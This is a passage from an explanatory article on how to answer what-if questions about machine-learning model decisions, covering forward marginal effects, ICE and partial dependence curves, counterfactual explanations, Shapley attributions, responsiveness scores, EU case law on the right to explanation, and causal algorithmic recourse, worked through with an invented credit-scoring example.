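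Allowing more terms in the regression raised CLEAR's score on the Pima data from 42% with at most 8 terms to 62% with at most 20. On the credit card data, the score rose from 27% to 38% with 11 terms and then hardly changed. An equation with 20 terms isn't easy to read, but CLEAR's reports can simplify it by filling in the person's values for the features that the user doesn't want to vary.

White and d'Avila Garcez left SHAP out because of their claim about it, so the table gives no evidence for or against that claim. Their *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) is more cautious, stating that KernelSHAP's coefficients "do not directly calculate" the effect of changing a feature's value. This wording allows for the indirect calculations that work for linear and additive models.

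The 2021 paper also has an example of CLEAR answering a forward question. A neural network gave a person in the Adult data a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised the probability to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, so the estimated effect was 0.35 and the true effect was 0.31. This is only one example, and the input changed was a category, not a number. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, repeats the result of the comparison with LIME but doesn't test it again. The figures in the table date from 2019, and the evidence for CLEAR still seems to come mainly from its developers' own experiments with small datasets.

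### Running the model on the changed input

Step 1 of CLEAR finds the exact b-perturbations before fitting any regression. Someone who only wants to know how much more income they need could stop there. Someone who wants to know the effect of a given change can run f on the changed input and subtract the original output.

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* develops this subtraction, the forward marginal effect, into an explanation method. The method works for any model, including trees, and gives the same answer every time, whereas repeated runs of LIME can differ. It also handles changes to several features at once, such as a higher income with lower savings, and changes to categorical features as well as numeric ones. The user chooses only the features and the size of the change. If the question doesn't determine the size, the paper suggests a natural unit, such as 1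 kg of body weight, or a measure of spread, such as one standard deviation.

The answer is exact, but it can still mislead a user who applies it to other changes. If ageing a patient by 10 years raises the predicted risk of diabetes by 5 percentage points, the user may assume that 5 years would raise it by 2.5. The paper therefore adds a non-linearity measure, which compares f with the straight line from the starting point to the end point. Let t run from 0 at the actual input to 1 at the changed one. Let f(t) be the model's output along the way, s(t) the height of the straight line, and m the average of f(t). The measure is

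NLM = 1 − ∫(f(t) − s(t))² dt / ∫(f(t) − m)² dt

with both integrals taken from 0 to 1. It is 1 if f is straight along the path, 0 if the straight line fits no better than a constant at the average output, and negative if the line fits worse than the constant.

For C and a rise of 10, the income points go from 36 to 40 in the first fifth of the path and then stay at 40. The straight line climbs steadily from 36 to 40, and its average squared distance from the curve is 3.413. The average of the income points is 39.6, and their average squared distance from it is 0.907. The measure is therefore

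1 − 3.413/0.907 = −2.76

which counts as severe non-linearity. The forward effect of 4 points is correct, but half the rise doesn't give half the effect. It gives all of it.

| C's rise in income | Forward marginal effect | Non-linearity measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 4 | −2.76 |

The paper also uses the measure to find a range of changes over which a user can safely interpolate. With the paper's threshold of 0.9, the range for C extends to a rise of about 2.4. For B, the formula gives 0/0, but interpolation is safe because the score is flat.

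*fmeffects* (Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues, 2023) describes software for these calculations and applies it to a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. For one day at 8°C, raising the temperature by 5°C adds 2,699 predicted rentals. The average effect of the same change over the dataset is 307, but this average describes few of the days. A decision tree fitted to the individual effects split the days at about 16°C. On days at or below that temperature, the 5°C increase adds 728 predicted rentals on average, and on warmer days it reduces them by an average of 196.

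The split also reduced the standard deviation of the effects, from 611 over all days to 437 and 355 within the two groups. These are still large compared with the group averages, so the average for cool days is a poor estimate for any particular cool day. The groups can also change if the data change slightly, because decision trees are unstable. In a white wine example from *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, the groups were stable. Raising the pH by 0.3 had an average effect of about zero on the predicted quality score, but it raised the score by 0.12 for wines with up to 11.4% alcohol and lowered it by 0.39 for stronger ones. A tree found the same split in all 500 random subsamples of the data.

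### Curves for one person and curves for a population

A user with no particular change in mind can vary the feature over its whole range and plot the outputs. When this is done for one person with all their other features fixed, the plot is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The forward marginal effect is the difference in height between two points on the curve. C's curve has the shape of g shifted up by C's savings, and C can use it to read the effect of any rise or fall in the feature.

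A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves of everyone in the dataset. Its value at an income of 35 is the model's average output if everyone had an income of 35 and kept their other features. Averaging can hide opposite effects. If the model is x_1x_2, and x_2 is 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, the partial dependence curve of x_1 is flat, although raising x_1 by 1 raises the output by 1 for the first half and lowers it by 1 for the second.

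Partial dependence also differs from the average forward effect, because it moves everyone from the same starting value. In the credit example, the partial dependence curve rises by 10 points between incomes of 30 and 35. Adding 5 to everyone's actual income would raise the score by only 4.7 points on average, because many incomes fall on the flat parts of g. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* proves that the two are equal when the model is linear in the feature.

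Accumulated local effects, introduced by Apley and Zhu, keep each person's feature value close to its actual value. The method divides the feature's range into short intervals. For the people whose value lies in a given interval, it moves that value from the lower end to the upper end, holds their other features fixed, and averages the changes in output. The curve is the running total of these averages, so each section of it is based on a different group of people.

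Suppose again that the model is x_1x_2 and that the two features are always equal in the population, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. A person has both features at 2 and asks what would happen if x_1 rose to 10.

| Curve | What happens to x_2 | Effect of raising x_1 from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ICE curve for this person | stays at 2 | 16 |
| Partial dependence | takes every value in the population, which averages 5 | 40 |
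| Accumulated local effects | is close to x_1 in every interval | 48 |

The person can get the right answer to their question only from the ICE curve. For this model, accumulated local effects give the same wrong result as the SHAP dependence plot, because both use data from people whose x_2 is as high as their x_1.

### Changes that leave the training data

The ICE curve's value of 16 comes from running the model on x_1 = 10 and x_2 = 2, a combination that doesn't occur in the population. Training does little to constrain a model's output for such inputs. Löwe and colleagues call this extrapolation, and they explain that Apley and Zhu developed accumulated local effects because partial dependence relies so heavily on it.

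*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* gives an example with a random forest trained on data that follow y = x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between −5 and 5. For inputs above 4, a step of 1 ends outside the data, and the forward effects no longer follow the pattern of the others because a forest's output stays constant beyond its outermost split. Between x = 4.5 and x = 5.5, for instance, x² rises from 20.25 to 30.25, but a forest trained only on x up to 5 can't reproduce the part of that rise beyond x = 5.

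The *fmeffects* software can exclude any point outside the range of the training data in at least one feature, before or after the change. For a rise of 5°C, this removed 48 of the 731 days in the bicycle data. When Löwe and colleagues also lowered the humidity by 10 percentage points and the wind speed by 5 miles per hour, it removed 117. Averages for different changes may therefore cover different days, which complicates comparisons.

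The check is weak when features are correlated. It tests each feature's range separately, so the input x_1 = 10, x_2 = 2 would pass even though the two features are always equal in the data. Löwe and colleagues mention a real example, in which a change in humidity usually comes with a change in temperature. Keeping the changes small makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Local regressions can also depend on unrealistic inputs. LIME and CLEAR both generate inputs by varying each feature independently, so a coefficient can depend on hundreds of feature combinations that rarely or never occur. This can happen even when the what-if question itself stays well within the data.

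How much extrapolation matters depends on what the user wants to know. Löwe and colleagues point out that forward effects outside the data are still valid descriptions of the model, but likely to be bad descriptions of the process that produced the data. If the bank will enter A's new income into the same model, A needs the model's output, even if little data supports it. A city planning its supply of bicycles needs a prediction close to the true demand, so it should distrust the forest's estimate for a day hotter than any on record.

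### Whether a direct query makes explanation unnecessary

For a single, fully specified question, running the model gives the exact answer, f(x + δe_j) − f(x), so there is no point in estimating it with a regression or attribution. CLEAR needs 50,000 evaluations to produce an approximation.

White and d'Avila Garcez have a reply in their 2021 paper, although they direct it at methods that report only a changed input that would alter the decision. They repeat their earlier objection to reporting thresholds alone, and add that such a report doesn't show the shape of a feature's effect. If Mr Jones would get his loan with a $35,000 salary, the model could be one in which salary has no effect until it reaches exactly that figure, or one that would accept $34,000 if he enrolled on an MBA. They compare this kind of reporting to doing physics by listing individual cases without looking for the equations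 behind them.

The reply applies equally to a single forward effect. C's 4 points for a rise of 10 don't show that a rise of 2 would have done as much. But C can query the model at more values, and an ICE curve for C's income from 0 to 60 in steps of €1,000 takes only 61 evaluations. The curve is a general rule about income for C, and it's exact at every point that C checks. White and d'Avila Garcez's argument therefore counts against relying on isolated answers, not against querying the model.

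It is stronger when several features can change together. A grid with 10 values for each of 5 features needs 100,000 evaluations, and no one could read the resulting table. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on repeated queries shows that this growth in the number of evaluations is unavoidable for models limited only in steepness. An equation with a few squares and products can summarise such a table and estimate the effects of changes that nobody has tried. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that an accurate equation may be too complicated for many users. They suggest that a data scientist may want the full equation, while a bank's customer may only want to know which features mattered most.

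Most customers can't run the bank's model, so they depend on what the bank chooses to give them. A bank that can compute SHAP values can also compute an ICE curve for income, usually with far fewer evaluations, and the curve would show A directly that €3,000 more income is enough to pass. If the bank supplies an equation instead, it can check the equation's estimates against the model for the changes customers are most likely to ask about, as CLEAR does for b-perturbations.

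## How counterfactual explanations differ from attributions, and how the two are combined

A bank that doesn't want to hand over a curve or an equation can give a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation, which is one example of an application it would have accepted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way of explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000.

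In its general form, a counterfactual explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v, and that it would have returned p′ if they had had the values v′ and all other variables had stayed the same. Because the other variables are held fixed, this is a statement about the model, and Wachter and colleagues stress that making it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world. Applicant A, who has an income of 30, savings of 18 and a score of 38, would learn that an income of 33 would have raised the score to 44, the pass mark.

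### The search for the nearest input

Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the target output and d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual input and the changed one. The number λ sets how heavily a missed target counts against a long move. The algorithm finds the best x′ for one λ, increases λ, and repeats this until the output is close enough to the target.

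Suppose only A's income can change, and a rise of t has a penalty of t/10. With λ = 0.1 the best rise is 2.875, which gives a score of 43.75. With λ = 1 it is 2.9875, which gives 43.975. The search approaches the pass mark from below, so a solution accepted as close enough may still fail. This may be why all the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues print for a diabetes risk example have a score of 0.51, when the target is 0.5.

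The search can also get stuck. At an income of 10, a small rise adds no points, so an algorithm that starts from the actual application and follows the slope of f would change only the savings. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result.

The answer depends on how one measures distance. As a first choice, they suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

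d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between people's values and the median value. In the invented population, the median income is 30 and half the incomes lie within 10 of it, so the MAD of income is 10. The table compares four ways for A to gain 6 points, using two possible MADs of savings and also the squared Euclidean distance, which sums the squared changes without scaling them.

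| Change to A's application | Distance if the MAD of savings is 10 | Distance if the MAD of savings is 40 | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| income +3 | **0.30** | 0.30 | 9 |
| savings +6 | 0.60 | **0.15** | 36 |
| income +1, savings +4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 17 |
| income +2.4, savings +1.2 | 0.36 | 0.27 | **7.2** |

Each column has a different nearest input, although the model and the applicant are the same. Minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to change a single feature, which is easier to communicate, while minimising the sum of squared changes tends to spread the changes across features.

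Wachter and colleagues show how the choice of distance changes a counterfactual, using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For each student, they looked for the nearest input that would give an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3. With the squared Euclidean distance, the nearest input had an impossible grade-point average of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6. This distance counts a change of one grade point the same as a change of one LSAT point, although grade-point averages span a much smaller range. When they scaled the squared changes by each feature's spread, the grade-point average was 2.9 and the LSAT score was 34.1. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the LSAT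 score rose to 34.9.

A near input may also be impossible. The network's data coded race as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned fractional and negative values, so the researchers had to force the variable to be 0 or 1. With images, the same kind of search finds adversarial perturbations, which people can barely see but which change the predicted class. These altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual input must be possible as well as near.

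### What A learns from each kind of explanation

| | SHAP attribution | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What the method needs | f, the input x and a baseline | f, the input x, a target output and a distance |
| What it returns | one number per feature | one changed input |
| Units | those of the output (points) | those of the features (thousands of euros) |
| Reference point | the average output over the baseline | the target output |
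| For A | income 0, savings 18 minus the population average | income 33 instead of 30 |
| Can one run of the model check it? | no, because each number averages many outputs | yes, except for the claim that no nearer input would do |

A counterfactual that changes only one feature gives one exact forward marginal effect, as a b-perturbation does. But the search chose a rise of 3, while A had asked about a rise of 5. If the bank had offered the combination of income +1 and savings +4, A would know only that the two changes together add 6 points, not how many each would add alone.

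The counterfactual also does not show how the present score arose, as White and d'Avila Garcez objected. Applicant D, with an income of 22 and savings of 34, gets 4 points for income and 34 for savings. D therefore scores 38, the same as A, and also needs a rise of 3 in income to pass. A and D would receive the same advice, although D's score comes almost entirely from savings. Their SHAP values for income, 0 for A and −16 for D, do show this difference.

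The two explanations fail in opposite ways. Many models that respond differently to A's pay rise give A the same SHAP value, and many applications with different compositions lead to the same counterfactual.

### Many counterfactuals, and the gaps between them

If A's income rises by a and savings by b, A passes whenever 2a + b is at least 6 and a is no more than 10. Infinitely many pairs meet these conditions, so the bank has to choose which to report. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual might change only something the person can't alter, even if changing something else would also work. They recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind.

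Even several counterfactuals show the model's output only at separate points, and the model can behave differently between them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a credit model made of many decision trees. The model rejected an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them if that share had been between 65.1% and 67.7%, or below 50.4%, but not between 50.4% and 65.1%. The nearest counterfactual is a reduction to just under 67.7%. An applicant who took this as the minimum reduction and cut the share to 60% would be rejected again.

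In another of their cases, the model would have approved an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 only if that income had been at least 581 lower. This counterfactual is correct about the model but bad advice for the applicant. It could still be useful to the bank, which presumably doesn't want a model that approves people for earning less.

Counterfactuals also give one-sided evidence about whether a model uses a feature. In the law school example, the searches that forced race to 0 or 1 changed it to white for both black students, with all three distances, which shows that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. For the three white students in the table, the searches on the same network did not change race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that doesn't alter a protected attribute is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. Similarly,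 a nonzero exact interventional SHAP value shows that the model uses a feature, but a value of zero doesn't show that the model ignores it.

### Dividing the change between its causes

When a counterfactual changes several features at once, Shapley values can measure how much each feature contributed if they are computed by comparing the actual input with the counterfactual input instead of with a population. For example, let f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2, and suppose the input moves from (2, 3) to (3, 5).

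| What changes | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 0 |
| x_1 only | 9 | 3 |
| x_2 only | 10 | 4 |
| both | 15 | 9 |

The separate gains add up to 7 of the total gain of 9, and the remaining 2 appear only when both features change. The Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the features, so x_1 gets 4 and x_2 gets 5, which add up to the total gain.

The two middle rows of the table are forward marginal effects, which show how the prediction changes when only one feature changes. Raising only x_1 to 3 increases the prediction by 3. The attribution for x_1 is 4 because it includes a point that depends on x_2 rising too. Someone who plans to make only one of the changes should therefore use the table rather than the attributions calculated from it.

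*Aumann-SHAP* questions whether equal halves are a fair way to divide the interaction. The method cuts each feature's move into small steps, treats every step as a separate player, and adds up the Shapley values of the steps that belong to the same feature. As the steps become smaller, the result for a smooth model approaches what Integrated Gradients gives for the interaction along the straight line between the two inputs. Take the interaction x_1x_2² and a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slopes are x_2² and 2x_1x_2, and both features equal t along the line, so

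share of x_1 = ∫ t² dt = 1/3

share of x_2 = ∫ 2t² dt = 2/3

with both integrals taken from 0 to 1. The equal split would be 1/2 each. For the plain product x_1x_2 in the table, the small steps make no difference, because the interaction grows equally fast in both directions, and the shares stay at 4 and 5.

The refinement seems to matter only occasionally. In an experiment on the German Credit data, it changed the order of the features for 17 of 138 applicants. For one applicant, whose score rose by 0.657, the amount attributed to having a checking account went from 0.333 to 0.439, and the amount attributed to a better credit history fell from 0.177 to 0.093. The method also needs many model evaluations when many features change. With five steps per feature, an interaction among six features takes 6⁶, or 46,656.

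For a heart disease model, the preprint compares a patient without the disease with one who has it, and divides the interaction of cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram measurement among the three. The equal split gives cholesterol +0.0034, and the small steps give it −0.0044. The preprint's stronger claim, that the positive number is a sign error that could misdirect treatment, goes too far. The whole interaction is only 0.0103, and both splits add up to it but use different conventions for sharing it. The small steps assume that the three measurements change together along a straight line, which nothing in the model implies. A doctor can't learn from either split what the model would predict if only the patient's cholesterol changed, because the effect of cholesterol on its own isn't part of the interaction.

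There is better evidence that such attributions can help choose which changes to make first. One test on handwritten digits turned an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing 109 pixels one at a time. The network gave the 7 a probability of at least a half after 4 or 5 pixels when the order followed either kind of Shapley value, and after 14 when it followed the size of each pixel's change. The test used only one pair of images, and the two Shapley rules performed almost identically.

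Attributions of this kind depend on which counterfactual is chosen. For one German Credit applicant, three search algorithms each found a different version of the application that would have succeeded. The checking account was the most important feature in two of them but not in the third.

Using a set of counterfactuals as the baseline may avoid the choice, but averaging over them removes the information about which changes would let A pass. With A's three routes (income +3, savings +6, and income +1 with savings +4) as equally likely baseline inputs, the SHAP value of income is −2.7 and that of savings is −3.3. They add up to −6, A's distance from the pass mark. An applicant who made up only the 2.7 points attributed to income would still be 3.3 points short.

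### Which features could change the decision

Lenders in the United States often give rejected applicants a list of features with no amounts. Cheon and colleagues report that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to state the "principal reasons" for a denial, that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends listing up to four, and that many lenders pick the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The applicant may well assume that changing one of the listed features would help.

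Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a responsiveness score instead. For feature j it is

μ_j(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = target output, for a random allowed change a to feature j )

The allowed changes respect limits, so nobody can become younger. They can also include knock-on effects, such as the applicant getting older as their account history grows. In an illustrative case, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The applicant could reduce the loans to two, one or none, and the model would approve two of these three cases, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1, while age can't be changed by choice and scores 0.

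Unlike an attribution, this directly summarizes what the model does with changed inputs, but it depends on the range of changes considered. If A's income can rise to at most €60,000, A passes in €27,000 of the €30,000 range, so the score for income is 90%. If it can rise to €100,000, the score is 96%. A needs exactly €3,000 more in both cases, but neither percentage shows that amount.

To test common practice, Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and listed up to four features for every applicant the models rejected. They grouped numeric features into discrete values so they could check every allowed change. The next table gives the results, as percentages of rejected applicants, for logistic regression and for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

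| Dataset and model | Could pass by changing one feature | LIME list includes such a feature | SHAP list includes such a feature | SHAP list includes one, after dropping unchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0 | 7.3 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3 | 6.8 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 68.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 32.7 |
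| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 34.5 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

On the HELOC data (applications for home equity credit) with logistic regression, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that would have been enough to get the applicant approved if it alone had changed. These figures somewhat understate how well the methods did, because 59% of the rejected applicants had no such feature. Among the 41% who did, SHAP found at least one for 55% and LIME for 18%. The results are much worse on the German Credit data, where about 70% of applicants could have passed by changing one feature, but the SHAP lists almost never included it.

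SHAP's low success rate has two causes. Only 9 of the 36 German Credit features can change at all, and SHAP does not account for which ones. When the other 27 are excluded, it succeeds for about a third of all rejected applicants, up from almost none, but this is still less than half of those it could have helped. The remaining failures occur because a feature can account for much of a score even when changing it would not change the decision.

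Lists based on responsiveness scores include only features that an applicant could change to get approved, but this isn't independent evidence that the method works, because the test uses the same quantity that the scores measure. A list can also be useful when it offers no way to get approved. Cheon and colleagues note that the American notices are meant to expose discrimination and wrong data as well as to help people get credit later. An applicant can't change their age, for example, but may want to complain if it is high on the list.

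They then repeated part of the experiment with exact numeric values, sampling 500 allowed changes for each changeable feature of 23,459 rejected applicants. Monthly income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP lists, but changing income alone could have led to approval in only 20.6% of those cases. Overall, 72% of the SHAP lists contained no feature that could have led to approval on its own, compared with 31% of the lists based on responsiveness. These shares rise to 94% and 68% if every change beyond some threshold must also work, and must go in the direction people would expect. Even when a list names the right features, applicants often also need to know in which direction and by how much to change them.

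All these experiments measure model behavior, and none tests how well people understand the explanations. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues remarked that nobody had yet studied how to convey the limits of local approximations such as LIME's to lay people, and they did not test their own proposal on people either. Someone who reads that an income of 33 would have been enough may predict the score at 35 better than someone who reads a list of SHAP values, but an experiment with readers is needed to find out.

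### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote partly in response to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They argued that it contained no legally binding right to an explanation of an automated decision, and proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could give voluntarily, without revealing how their models work.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of the law in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the firm D & B rated her not creditworthy. The judgment (available in English on the legal database BAILII) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a decision was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of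 their data it used.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court had asked for much more, including the mathematical formula, the value given to the woman for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. If the score adds up points, this information would have let her work out the result of any change in her data. The Court held that a complex formula alone doesn't meet the requirement, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

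In the passage closest to a what-if question, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that the Viennese court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The press release says that giving this information "could in particular be appropriate", and neither text makes it compulsory.

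The wording seems to allow both kinds of answer. The bank could tell A that €3,000 more income would have been enough, or that €5,000 more would have given a score of 48. A's SHAP values could help show which data the bank used, but A couldn't derive either statement from them.

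## From the model's output to outcomes in the world

If the bank tells A that €5,000 more income would have given a score of 48, the statement is correct about the model, but it assumes that A's savings stay at 18. If A gets such a pay rise, A will probably save some of it, and the next application will show higher savings as well as a higher income. The bank also wants to know whether A would repay, and some changes raise the score without making repayment any more likely.

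### Pearl's three steps

A causal counterfactual includes the knock-on effects of a change for one particular person. The computer scientist Judea Pearl computes it from a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each quantity in terms of its direct causes and an unobserved factor of its own. For the credit example, suppose that

savings = 0.5 × income + U

where U covers everything else that affects a person's savings, such as rent or an inheritance. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, apply Pearl's method to people whom a model has rejected. For A and a rise of 5, the steps are as follows.

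1. Infer A's unobserved factor (abduction). A has an income of 30 and savings of 18, so U = 18 − 15 = 3.
2. Set the changed quantity (action). Income becomes 35, and U stays at 3.
3. Recompute what follows from it (prediction). Savings become 17.5 + 3 = 20.5, and the score becomes 30 + 20.5 = 50.5.

The score rises by 12.5 points. Income adds 10 of these directly, as in the query with savings held fixed, and 2.5 through savings. Each extra €1,000 of income now adds 2.5 points instead of 2, so the smallest income rise that lets A pass falls from €3,000 to €2,400 (6/2.5 = 2.4 thousand).

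The causal equations predict what A's next application will contain, and the bank's model f still scores it. The answer for A therefore comes from querying f directly, but at the input (35, 20.5) instead of (35, 18).

Knock-on effects can also work against the applicant. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), a lender grants a loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1, on a standardised scale. A person with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if each extra unit of income raises spending by α, the gap grows by only 1 − α per unit, and the person needs 0.5/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 the person needs 1, twice the original figure, and if α is 1 or more, no increase in income is enough.

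Holding all other features fixed sometimes also gives the right answer about the world. Karimi and colleagues prove that, apart from rare special cases, people who make a recommended change end up at exactly the predicted input only if the features they change don't affect other features. In A's world, income affects savings but savings don't affect income, so advice to save €6,000 more needs no correction. Advice about income has to account for the resulting change in savings.

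### What one has to know first

The three steps require the causal graph (which quantities affect which), the equations, and the absence of hidden common causes. Data on income and savings alone can't establish these. Suppose people who earn €1,000 more have €500 more in savings on average. At least three causal explanations could fit that pattern.

| Why people with higher incomes have more savings | Effect on A's score of a rise of 5 in income |
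|---|---|
| Each extra €1,000 of income adds €500 to savings | +12.5 |
| Income adds €250, and the rest is due to age, which raises both | +11.25 |
| Age raises both, and income has no effect on savings | +10 |

The bank's model is the same in every row. Age is a hidden common cause here, because the data don't record it.

Even with the right causal graph, predicting how a change would affect a particular person requires the equations. Plečko and colleagues give two causal models in which X is 0 or 1 and a person needs W to be at least 1 for approval. In the first, W = X + U. In the second, W = U when X is 0 and W = 1 − U when X is 1. Because U follows a normal distribution centred on zero, both models produce the same data, and an experiment that assigned X at random would give the same results under either. But the models can disagree about a single person. If someone has X = 0 and W =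 −0.5, then U = −0.5 in both models. Raising X to 1 gives W = 0.5 under the first model, so the person is still rejected, but W = 1.5 under the second, so the person is approved.

Someone who knows the graph but not the equations can use averages instead. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee a successful recommendation without the full causal model. It also reports a method that needs only the graph and succeeds with high probability. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes such an estimate as an average over people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. A pay rise changes both of A's features, income and savings, so the average is over the whole population. If U averages zero, the estimated score at an income of 35 is 30 +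 17.5 = 47.5. This is 3 points below A's own figure because it leaves out A's U.

A's U may also change before the next application. Plečko and colleagues compare this to a student who retakes an exam after attending office hours. The student's ability is much the same, but their sleep and stress may differ. If A raises their income by the required 2.4 but a large bill lowers U from 3 to 1, the new score is 24.8 + 17.2 = 42, and A fails again. Earlier methods assume that U stays the same. Plečko and colleagues let it change and estimate how strongly the results before and after the action are related. Ideally they estimate this from records of the same people at both times. Without them, they have to assume the form of the relationship.

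*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's ladder of causation to set out what evidence causal claims need. The ladder's three levels apply to A's savings as follows.

| Level | Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | People who earn more have more savings | Observed data |
| Intervention | Raising people's incomes would raise their savings on average | An experiment, or a causal graph without hidden common causes |
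| Counterfactual | With €5,000 more income, A would have had savings of 20.5 | The equations and A's own data as well |

Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues focus mainly on research into the internal workings of large language models. Researchers may find, for example, internal activity that predicts when a model will refuse a harmful request. That finding doesn't show that changing the activity would change how often the model refuses. Even an experiment that showed such an effect on average wouldn't show what the model would have done with a particular prompt if the activity had been different.

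A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The study judged the claims largely by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and acknowledges that these may only reflect the field's writing habits. The figure is therefore a better measure of wording than of how many findings are wrong.

Most of these difficulties don't arise for questions about the model f itself, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input has no unobserved factor to infer.

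### Attributions that include knock-on effects

A feature can affect an outcome in the world without affecting a model's prediction of it. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X determines M, and M determines the outcome Y. A model that predicts Y from M alone is perfectly accurate. Changing X in the world changes Y, even though changing it in the model's input has no effect on the prediction.

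*Causal Shapley Values* proposes attributions that give X some credit in such cases. The value of a coalition becomes

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means that someone sets the features in S to their actual values from outside, and the absent features then respond as the causal graph says they would. Interventional SHAP leaves such responses out.

Applicant B has an income of 50. Suppose U averages zero and doesn't depend on income, so average savings are 15. If income joins the coalition first, B's 40 income points replace the average of 20, and expected savings rise from 15 to 25, so income adds 30 points. If savings join first, their value is already set, and income adds only 20. The causal Shapley value of income is the average of 30 and 20, which is 25, made up of a direct effect of 20 and an indirect effect of 5 through savings.

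| Applicant | Income | Interventional SHAP value of income | Causal Shapley value of income | Effect of a rise of 5, including savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 0 | +12.5 |
| B | 50 | +20 | +25 | +2.5 |
| C | 38 | +16 | +18 | +6.5 |

The causal values are no better at predicting the effect of a pay rise. A's income still gets a value of 0, because it is average and the method compares A with the population. The causal graph changes which features get credit, but each feature still gets only one number.

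The split into direct and indirect effects is still informative. *Causal Shapley Values* compares two 13°C days, one in autumn and one in winter, using a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Ordinary interventional values are the same for both days, but the causal values differ because the season affects the temperature, and 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The paper also describes a variant that always adds causes before their effects, so the cause gets all the credit for an indirect effect. With this variant, B's income would get 30.

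### Recommending actions instead of inputs

Counterfactual explanations look for the nearest input that would get a favorable output from the model. Karimi and colleagues propose looking instead for the action that takes the least effort, where an action sets one or more features and the causal equations determine the rest. In their example, a bank approves applicants if their salary plus five times their account balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If only one of the two changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000).

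Another test of the method used the German Credit data. According to the ordinary counterfactual, one 32-year-old man whom the model classed as risky could have passed by waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, because a smaller loan would also have a shorter repayment period. Over 50 such people, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree.

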